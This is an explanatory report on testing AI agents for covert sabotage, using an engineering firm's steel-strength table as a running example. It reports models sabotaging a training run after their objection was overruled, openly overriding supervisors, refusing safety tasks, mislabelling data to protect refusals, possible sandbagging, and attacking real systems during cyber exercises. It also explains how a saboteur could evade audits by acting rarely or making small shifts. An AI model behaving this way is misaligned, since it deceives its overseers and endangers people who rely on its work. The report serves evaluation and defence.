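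Models can sustain long technical work in the open. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The checking program rejects any faulty step immediately, so the model can go back and correct it. A model attempting covert sabotage doesn't get this feedback, because it can't ask the reviewer whether anything looked odd.

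To test whether instances of a model act consistently, researchers could give several of them the same secret plan and put them through weeks of simulated maintenance without a shared conversation. They would then count how often one instance undid or contradicted another's work. If the instances did badly, the cause might be the limited memory the testers allowed them, and a firm that lets its agents keep notes would remove that obstacle.

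Ordinary tests of technical skill won't settle whether a model is capable of covert sabotage, because models now score near the top of many of them. Such tests can no longer distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far more capable. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated in this way.

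### Keeping a secret

An agent might carry out sabotage without error but fail to keep it secret, for example by mentioning the change in a weekly summary. To measure secrecy, Anthropic gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another model question them at length. No recent model kept the password reliably. *Covert Capabilities*, a digest of the Mythos Preview results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept it about 20% of the time after 120 turns, while Mythos Preview's rate was close to zero by turn 60 to 80.

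Surprisingly, the newer and more capable model did worse. One explanation is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, since a model with something to hide might benefit from appearing unable to hide it. Anthropic thought this unlikely. Mythos Preview did as well as other models or slightly better in most situations, and did worse mainly when the questioner wrote the opening of the model's reply, a weakness it shared with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Faking such a specific pattern would take great skill.

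But Anthropic couldn't rule out sandbagging. In a separate test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and cyber tests and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Those tests measure dangerous knowledge, so the check is weak evidence of whether the model holds back in tests of secrecy.

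The password test may be unrealistically hard because the secret is in the model's instructions, where it is easy to let slip. Anthropic points out that a goal acquired in training might leak less. The test more closely resembles a case in which an employee has told the agent to falsify the figure, since the secret is then also in the agent's instructions.

An agent that fails under interrogation also might not give itself away in normal work, where nobody asks it 100 questions about one number. The result is more useful to an investigator who already has doubts about an agent, because it suggests that long and varied questioning is worth the effort.

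### Judging when to act

To sabotage work covertly, a model needs a realistic idea of how likely each attempt is to be noticed. An agent that changes a figure in a table just before an auditor compares the table with a steelmaker's data will be caught. Anthropic has no test designed for this ability, so it told Mythos Preview to attempt side tasks only when confident of going unnoticed. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work. The first result may therefore have been a coincidence, and one task is weak evidence anyway.

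A saboteur could also avoid detection by acting very rarely. Suppose an agent corrupts one job in 1,000 at random. The chance that an audit of 500 jobs includes no corrupted jobs is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In a million jobs, the agent would still corrupt about 1,000.

Acting at random is hard for a model. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of cases. The models could take the action at a low rate when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for creating one. Without that help, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples, and neither did any other model tested.

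The test is good evidence that the models can't hit a target rate of 1% unaided, but weaker evidence that they never act. If a model took an action once in 10,000 cases, a run of 4,000 samples would miss it about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic makes a similar point, that a model is harder to catch if it acts less often than it intends to. The test also doesn't cover an agent that waits for a particular occasion. The fast16 malware, for example, corrupted only one kind of simulation rather than acting at random.

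### Reasoning without revealing the plan

A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning only if it can work the plan out without writing it down. Anthropic calls this opaque reasoning and distinguishes it from secrecy. A model can keep a password secret without any calculation, but it may need a lot of calculation to decide which of 300 strength figures to falsify.

Testers can measure opaque reasoning by changing what the model is allowed to write. Mythos Preview solved much longer maths problems with written reasoning than without it. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" helped slightly, which suggests that the model can do a little reasoning that its text doesn't show. Replacing the written reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt performance on maths, so the model was probably not encoding hidden information in its wording. Anthropic has little confidence that any model's written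 reasoning is complete, but it argued that Mythos Preview would struggle to carry out a complicated plan without leaving some trace there.

The September results limit that argument. Mythos 5.1 did about as well on SHADE-Arena with its lengthy reasoning switched off as with it at maximum. On LinuxArena, it completed the side task in about half its attempts while writing almost no reasoning, although the monitor noticed many of them. Written reasoning is a useful safeguard only against sabotage complicated enough to need it, and changing one number in a familiar table probably isn't that complicated.

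Anthropic also tested whether models can control what they write, for instance by avoiding a given word in their reasoning while answering difficult science questions. Mythos 5.1 did this better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. That description seems right, because avoiding a word is much easier than concealing a purpose.

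A mistake in training may have contributed to Mythos Preview's control over its written reasoning. In about 8% of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, the program that assigned the rewards could see that reasoning. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that earned higher rewards, but Anthropic doesn't know how much difference it made.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model is not hiding a plan. Using a tool that puts internal states into words, Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action it seemed to have already decided on. The company did not consider this a sign of serious misalignment, but an investigator reading such a transcript could still easily mistake the model's justification for the cause of its action.

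### Which abilities are present

By late 2026, the strongest Claude models appear to have enough technical skill and understanding of their surroundings for covert sabotage. They can also make some harmful changes unnoticed when told to, though a monitor that reads everything stops most attempts. They still seem weak at keeping a secret under long questioning and at acting at a chosen low rate without help. They also seem unreliable at judging the right moment to act, but the evidence comes from tests designed for something else.

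The least understood abilities are predicting what specialists will accept and sticking to a hidden plan for weeks. Testing each ability separately also does not show whether a model could combine them all in one operation. Hubinger proposed testing this with a war game. One instance of the model devises a strategy for deceiving a simulated AI company and writes it down as instructions. Other instances then try to carry it out in a realistic setting, where they cannot consult each other unless they find a covert way to do so. An umpire decides whether the company would have caught them. Human teams also play, so that the difficulty can be set at a level where most unprepared teams fail and at least some well-prepared teams succeed.

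A model that lost this game with every strategy it could think of would be very unlikely to carry out sabotage that requires coordinated deception. Hubinger assumed that the testers had already dealt with sandbagging, and he did not expect that anyone could build the full version soon.

Anthropic produced the 2026 scores itself and tested only Claude models, so a firm using an OpenAI or Google model can't assume that its model has the same weaknesses. These weaknesses are also less reassuring when a person directs the sabotage. An engineer with a grudge already knows the target, what colleagues will believe and when the auditor is coming, so the agent only has to make the change look ordinary and avoid mentioning it.

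## Assessing whether a model, or a person directing it, would attempt sabotage

An agent that can falsify the steel's strength may never do it. Propensity is how often a model does something when it has the opportunity, and researchers measure it by creating opportunities and watching what the model does. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that current models "do not appear to sabotage on their own", although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. They cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Those tests are probably still the most direct evidence.

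### Research assistants in a simulated AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside a frontier AI company, while a separate model simulated the users' messages and the output of every tool. The assistant might have to generate training data or choose a monitor, often for safety work such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the assistant itself was the model being changed. In the main scenarios, the simulating model had instructions to get the assistant to sabotage the task without the user noticing.

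The round produced no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage, but researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for a less-than-ideal choice.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declined the safety tasks, arguing for example that a model's self-preservation was sometimes worth keeping. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help UK AISI's own staff format the text of the scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Such refusals are a nuisance, but the team at least knows the work has not been done.

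A later round tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage, and almost no refusals from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In the paper of the same name, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. These may be ordinary failures, but deliberate underperformance would look much the same, so the finding of no sabotage depends on how well the graders could distinguish the two.

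UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Another model wrote the beginning of a realistic attempt, and the tested model took over as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%, and UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview's was so much higher.

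These continuation tests can't show how often a model would start sabotage, but they matter to the pressure-vessel firm because the instance that maintains the strength table next month will inherit the previous instance's edits and notes. If only 7% of new instances continue the sabotage, a plan that needs each of them to take an active part will soon fail. But a false figure already in the table will stay there until someone corrects it, whether or not later instances continue the sabotage, so the firm would learn more from testing how often a new instance notices the problem and reports it.

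### A training run that models objected to

The clearest evidence that a model may sabotage work without being told to is a simulated training run that Gemini 3.1 Pro spoiled. The run was part of a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent. The project lead overruled Gemini, restricted where it could post, and left it in charge of the run. Gemini then made the run do nothing while the run's records showed success.

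Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models through this scenario 20 times each and used another model to classify the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs, covertly in 11 and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, making an unauthorised backup without mentioning it. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs. Open interventions were much more common, and every model made at least two. Claude Opus 4.6 made 13, Kimi K2.6 ten and Claude Opus 4.7 two. Many models evidently treated the objection as serious enough to overrule their supervisors.

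Twenty clean runs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a model sabotages covertly in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − *p*)^20. This falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%, so with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about one run in seven. For 200 clean runs the same calculation gives 1.5%. (The Wilson formula, which Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, gives slightly higher limits of 16.1% and 1.9%.)

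The 1.5% limit applies to the average of the ten models, not to each one. If one model sabotaged 10% of the time and the other nine never did, the average would be 1%, and that one model would have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage. Kimi's single covert act in 20 runs does not clearly distinguish it from the ten, since its Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6%. Gemini's interval, 34% to 74%, is clearly higher.

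More runs would narrow these ranges, but it would still be unfair to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looking for failures. The scenario is therefore more likely to expose failures in those models than in others. Another model might sabotage a project over an objection that nobody thought to test.

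In the same study, four of the Claude models with clean records in the training scenario also labelled transcripts in which a model refused unethical orders. The instructions said that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. The four models mislabelled 62% to 83% of cases. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, although the transcripts and correct answers were the same. Stricter labelling rules cut the errors sharply but did not eliminate them. A false label does far less damage than a ruined training run, but these labels looked like ordinary work, and the models' records in the training scenario did not predict them.

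### The dispute over contrived tests

One could reasonably argue that few real agents will ever be in Gemini's position, because the scenario combined a moral objection, a dismissive manager, disabled safety checks and an unguarded way to interfere. A model might also treat such a situation as fiction and act as the story seems to require.

The case for contrived tests is that serious sabotage may be rare. If a model sabotaged one ordinary job in 10,000, testers would need to examine about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and they would still have to recognise it. Searching for the conditions that provoke sabotage is much quicker, and testers can do it before anyone gives the model more authority. Lynch and colleagues present their cases as early warnings and caution against treating the frequencies in their tests as rates for real use.

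Both sides have a point, because they want different things from the tests. A contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible and what provokes it, but not how common it is. An assessor can then check whether the same conditions exist in the system under review. At the engineering firm, the danger would be an agent that has objected to a project and can still change it unsupervised. The firm can avoid this by reassigning the work while a person considers the objection.

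Evaluation awareness is a harder problem because it can distort the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, since nobody seems to be at risk, while a model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better.

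In 12 of 20 runs of the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to mean much. An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. In that case, at least, awareness of the test had been making the model look safer than it was.

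Making simulations more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. UK AISI copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran its own staff's everyday tasks through the simulation. Models could barely distinguish these from real work. The best was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, but that it matters less if a real task of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious.

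The problem is growing as models improve. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack outsiders unrelated to the task. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in 2% of samples, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

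A perfect score can also mislead if the model refrained because sabotage looked difficult. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, and seldom the harm or the limits of the task. It might try if an attack were easier, so an assessor who sees a rate of zero should find out why the model held back.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment with live monitoring. It points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using the model. The argument is persuasive, and a firm can apply it by closely monitoring a new agent's first months of real work. But a model that attempted sabotage only when it was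 confident of escaping notice might pass the tests and behave well under monitoring too.

### Harm without a hidden goal

Some of the worst known behaviour by AI agents involved no secret plan. In September 2026 Anthropic reassessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

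In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

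Several experiments support this reading. When researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when it decided to upload the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped taking the original route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated target instead.

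The model's answers also depended on whether it was told they would stay private. When asked about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of private ones. Readings of its internal state weakly suggested that it had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive.

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's project. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked in every sample when left to continue the task. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

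A model's account of its beliefs is therefore weak evidence of its motive, and what it says it would do is weak evidence of its propensity. If the engineering firm's agent explains that it took the strength table for test data, the engineers should test that explanation rather than simply accept or reject it. They can rerun the job in fresh instances with the table clearly marked as live. AI monitors, like people, can accept a model's account too readily. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

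The other incidents had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that it had no permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command to give up did not work.

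Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. The incidents were not covert sabotage, because there was no aim to cause damage, but the harm to the victims was the same. At the engineering firm, a manager might tell the agent to get a design through its safety check by Friday when no honest change would make it pass. The agent might decide that the steel's strength was only a provisional value and raise it. Tests for hidden goals would miss this risk, so the firm should also give the agent some tasks that it can't complete honestly and check whether it says so.

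Instructions about what is off limits may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that works for hours may be thousands of actions away from its original instructions, so denying it access to the strength table is safer than asking it not to touch the table.

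The incidents also weaken the argument that a new model is safe because its predecessors were. Mythos 5 scored worse for biased reasoning than both Mythos Preview before it and Mythos 5.1 after it. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but thinks that leaving out some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure probably contributed. It left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Customers would have had no way of knowing about the change, so they should repeat their own tests whenever the model is updated.

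### When a person gives the instruction

No comparable tests measure how often people would use an AI for sabotage, so an assessor has to start by asking who would gain from it. For the pressure-vessel firm, the candidates include a competitor who would profit from expensive delays, hostile states, and employees with a grudge. A manager who wants a cheap design to pass might falsify the figure without wanting any vessel to fail.

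Some of these people have more reason than others to hide sabotage. A state that fears retaliation has a strong reason to make damage look accidental, and so does an employee who hopes to keep a job. A terrorist group that wants publicity has less reason to hide its attack, unless it needs time to do more damage first. Most people with a motive never act on it, so a list of motives can help decide whose access to examine but is a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

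An employee who wanted to falsify the table once had to do it personally or persuade a colleague, who might refuse or report the request. An agent can also refuse, but not reliably. In the fraud case from the summer study, GPT-5.5 altered records for a dishonest founder in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models generally gave harmful help when they failed to recognise the harm. Refusals are therefore most useful against a person who reveals the purpose of a request, which someone telling an agent to update a strength value need not do.

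A model that refuses a request may also comply when the request is repeated. In UK AISI's first round, models working on their own sometimes refused a task, then did it after two or three automatic reminders, having concluded that it was harmless. Those tasks were legitimate, so the models were arguably right to comply, but a dishonest user can repeat a request too. The firm can make refusals more useful by sending a record of them to someone other than the person who made the request. Otherwise a would-be saboteur is the only one who learns of the refusal, and can try again.

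Developers also limit who can use their most capable models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected US organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, because of what it can do in cybersecurity and biology. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same underlying model with tighter restrictions. Such limits keep out many strangers but do little to stop a trusted employee at an approved organisation from using the model for sabotage. They don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

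The safeguards on public models have a similar gap. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, each within its first few thousand words, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. Falsifying one number in an engineering table doesn't look like hacking, so the firm's own permissions matter more, especially who can instruct the agent and whether a second person has to approve a change to the table.

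Restricting access also hinders assessors. The UK's testers did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so they could not examine it while Anthropic could still easily change its safeguards. When fewer outsiders can test a model, its customers depend more on the developer's own account of how it behaves.

### Models that someone has altered

If someone has altered the model itself, the person instructing it may be honest. Training can change a model's propensities. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Nobody had trained that version to serve a hidden party. Its willingness to attack was a side effect of that training, so a harmful change in a model does not prove that anyone intended it.

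There is less evidence about deliberate alterations. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks could detect models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. A model with a secret loyalty would hide it and so be harder to catch. According to the title of the paper on narrow secret loyalties, they dodge "black-box audits", which examine a model's behaviour but not its internal workings.

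These experiments show that people can build such models and that some audits miss them, but not how often anyone has done this to a model that customers use. An assessor who gives a precise probability for this is guessing and should say so.

Ordinary propensity tests are of little use against a narrow loyalty. The limit of 1.5% for 200 clean runs holds only if the tests resemble the situations in which the model would attempt sabotage. If the model falsifies figures only for vessels going to one country, even 20,000 clean runs on other projects would not detect this. The firm should test the agent on copies of its real projects, with the real names of customers and places, and change those names to see whether the results change. It can also give the same work to a model from a different developer, which is unlikely to share the hidden loyalty, and have an engineer investigate any differences.

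## Checking results for subtle corruption

Tests of an agent's behaviour can't rule out sabotage, so the pressure-vessel firm also has to check the agent's work. A 5% error in the steel's strength is hard to spot because honest work often varies by that much.

### Why small errors blend in

Measurements vary even without wrongdoing. Ten samples cut from one steel plate break at slightly different loads, so a laboratory result just below the reference value may mean nothing. Honest mistakes are also common. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) cites a replication project that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals. Because careful people also write faulty code, a fault in the agent's code is weak evidence of sabotage.

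Competent analysts also reach different answers from the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) recruited 457 analysts to re-examine 100 published studies. At least five analysts tested one claim from each study, using whatever method they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Estimates of the effect's size varied more, with only 34% falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original (the standard deviation measures how widely individual values spread). Neither larger samples nor greater self-rated expertise brought closer agreement.

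Experimental results held up better under reanalysis than observational ones did, and engineering calculations probably leave less room for choice than social science. But the firm's engineers still have to decide which laboratory results to exclude as faulty and how to fit a curve to a few measurements at high temperature. A reviewer who would have chosen differently can't tell from the choice alone whether the agent meant to mislead.

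People also look harder at results that surprise them. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn observed scientists analysing data and found that they paid more attention to anomalies than to expected results, and kept returning to the anomalies. Ferman and Finamor tested whether this affects which errors people find. They gave 1,036 applicants for World Bank research jobs data from a fictional trial of a teaching programme. The data used 99 for missing test scores, as the accompanying notes explained. Applicants who overlooked this would calculate a false effect, when the true effect was about zero. The experimenters randomised whether the first false effect would be a benefit, which earlier studies had led the applicants to expect, or a harm.

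Of the applicants in the main analysis, 7.8% spotted the error in the first question when it produced the expected benefit. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised this rate by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. The evidence for this increase is only moderate, because the estimate is borderline statistically significant and depends mostly on an analysis they had not planned in advance. These doubts don't apply to the low overall rate. About nine in ten applicants missed the error in the first question whichever result they saw, although they were applying for a job and the notes told them what 99 meant.

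People are probably least likely to scrutinize a corrupted result when it is the one they hoped for, such as a design passing its safety check just before a deadline. The firm should therefore decide before anyone sees the results which ones to examine closely.

### How many measurements a small shift takes

Some errors are too small to see in one measurement but show up in the average of many. Suppose the firm wants to know whether steel from a new supplier is weaker than steel from the old one. It tests two groups of samples and compares their averages. The number of samples it needs in each group depends on the size of the shift it wants to detect, *d*, and on the standard deviation of individual measurements, *s*:

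*n* per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

The two numbers in the first bracket are standard values from the list in *Statistical primer*. The value 1.960 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so if the two steels are equally strong, the test will still show a difference one time in 20. The value 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d* if there is one.

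If individual samples vary with a standard deviation of 20 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress), then a shift of 10 MPa is half a standard deviation, and the firm needs 15.7 × 4, or about 63, samples per group to detect it. To detect a shift of 2 MPa, a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs 15.7 × 100, or about 1,570, per group. Halving the shift quadruples the number of samples needed, so a saboteur who can settle for a small effect is much harder to detect.

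At the usual 80% power, the test also misses one real shift in five. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. For pressure vessels, a miss is probably the more serious error, since it may kill people, while a false alarm takes some laboratory time. Increasing the power to 95% raises the multiplier from 15.7 to 26, so the firm needs 104 samples per group to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

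Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to plan for the smallest difference that would matter, which is good advice here too. Designers add a safety margin to every vessel, and the firm can work out how large an error would use it up. If that error is three standard deviations, a handful of samples is enough to detect it. The firm also needs fewer samples if it compares the steel with a fixed figure in the table rather than with a second group of samples. One group of 32 is then enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation at 80% power.

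Comparing two groups can't reveal a bias they share, however many samples the firm tests. Suppose the testing machine reads 15 MPa too high. If the true strengths are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the firm will on average find a difference of (*m*₁ + 15) − (*m*₂ + 15), which is just *m*₁ − *m*₂. The bias cancels out, so the firm can't tell from the comparison that both steels are weaker than measured. With 1,570 samples per group, chance would typically move each average by only about 0.5 MPa, but the 15 MPa error would remain, and the firm would be more confident in a wrong figure.

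*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a large survey in India in 2021, with a median sample of 25,000 people, overestimated the share of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose, with an average error of 37%. A survey with a median sample of only 2,700 had an average error of 14%. According to a statistics textbook from Macmillan, averaging reduces variation, but reducing bias takes a better instrument. For the firm, a better instrument means comparing the agent's result with something the agent could not have influenced.

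### How well auditors find sabotage

A firm could have experts read the work for signs of sabotage instead of testing the results. In November 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most realistic test so far of how well this works. Shenoy and colleagues chose ten new research questions in AI safety. One human researcher answered each honestly, then repeated nine of the experiments while trying to reach a misleading conclusion unnoticed. This produced 22 research records, ten honest and 12 sabotaged, each with a report, code, results and a log of file changes and commands.

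Twenty-five human auditors did 104 audits, with 90 minutes of active work for each audit. They had more help than most firms would give a reviewer. They knew that about half the records were sabotaged, had two AI-written audits to start from, and could use other AI assistants and run experiments with as much computing power as they wanted.

The auditors still did little better than guessing. Their AUROC was 0.59, meaning that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record showed more suspicion than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the result is compatible with either no ability or moderate ability to detect sabotage. The auditors' final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than if they had answered 50% every time. Larger distortions of the conclusion did not reliably make them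 more suspicious.

Identifying what was wrong was even harder. The saboteur had used 33 separate mechanisms. In 17% of cases, auditors fully identified the mechanism used, and in 74% they missed it completely. For 16 of the 33, no human auditor identified the mechanism even partially.

The best AI auditors scored higher than the human auditors, even though the AIs could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the mechanisms, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. The sample of experiments was small, so these leads could still be due to chance. The human auditors also used older AI assistants, so the comparison isn't purely between people and machines.

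Splitting the time among several people may help. When Shenoy and colleagues combined three people's reports after 30 minutes each, the combined reports scored 39% on identifying the most important mechanisms, with half credit for partial answers. A single person's report after 90 minutes scored 25%. But the combined score assumes that someone can pick out the correct suggestions. The auditors' confidence was a poor guide, with a median of 30% for suggestions that matched a real mechanism and 20% for the rest.

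All the sabotage came from one person, whose habits may have made it unusually easy or hard to find. That person also knew the honest result before starting, which a real saboteur often would not. When researchers tried to predict the outcomes of six of the experiments, they got only about 40% fully right. Because honest research often surprises people, a surprising result is also weak evidence of sabotage. The saboteur's task was harder than a real one's in another way, because a real saboteur could avoid difficult projects. No human or AI auditor identified either of the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch.

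The earlier *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat better detection. The best AI auditor had an AUROC of 0.77 and the human auditors 0.68, and both located the sabotage about half the time. That test used code from published research, and Shenoy and colleagues suggest that models may have remembered the correct version from their training. Models would not have that advantage when checking a firm's unpublished work.

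### What an alarm is worth

Half the records in the Redwood study were sabotaged, while in real work the base rate, or the share of projects that someone has sabotaged, is presumably far lower. At one possible threshold for raising an alarm, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones. If an organisation audited 10,000 projects with those rates, and 100 of the projects were sabotaged, the results would be:

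| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Honest | 3,069 | 6,831 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,120 | 6,880 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 3,120 alarms would be real, about 1.6%. A manager who treated every alarm as proof would accuse about 60 honest teams for each dishonest one. A clean audit would also be weak evidence of safety, since 0.7% of the projects that passed would have been sabotaged, compared with 1% of all projects before the audit.

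Auditing the flagged projects again would not solve the problem. If the second audit had the same rates and made its errors independently, it would flag 26 of the sabotaged projects and 951 of the honest ones. Three-quarters of the sabotaged projects would have passed one audit or the other, and 97% of the remaining alarms would be false. The first audit's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31% to about 0.5%, with no loss of detection, for even half of its alarms to be real.

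These figures are only an illustration. Auditors who thought sabotage was rare would raise fewer alarms, both true and false, and nobody knows the true base rate. But the calculation is a good reason not to make "does this look like sabotage?" the main question in a routine review. It is usually easier to check whether the result is correct, and finding an honest mistake is useful too.

### Checking whether the result is correct

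The easiest check is to rerun the calculation from the saved code and inputs. This exposes reported numbers that the code never produced and one-off faults, such as a computer running out of memory. If the calculation involves random numbers, several reruns also show how much the answer normally varies. But a rerun repeats any error in the code or inputs, and using another computer doesn't help if it has the same fault, as happened with fast16.

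A more thorough check is independent reimplementation, in which someone who has not seen the original code or its result writes a new program from the same requirements, and the firm compares the answers. Hiding the original result matters because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expected. Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker AI repeat an experiment without seeing the original findings, then use its own results to audit the original, but they did not test this.

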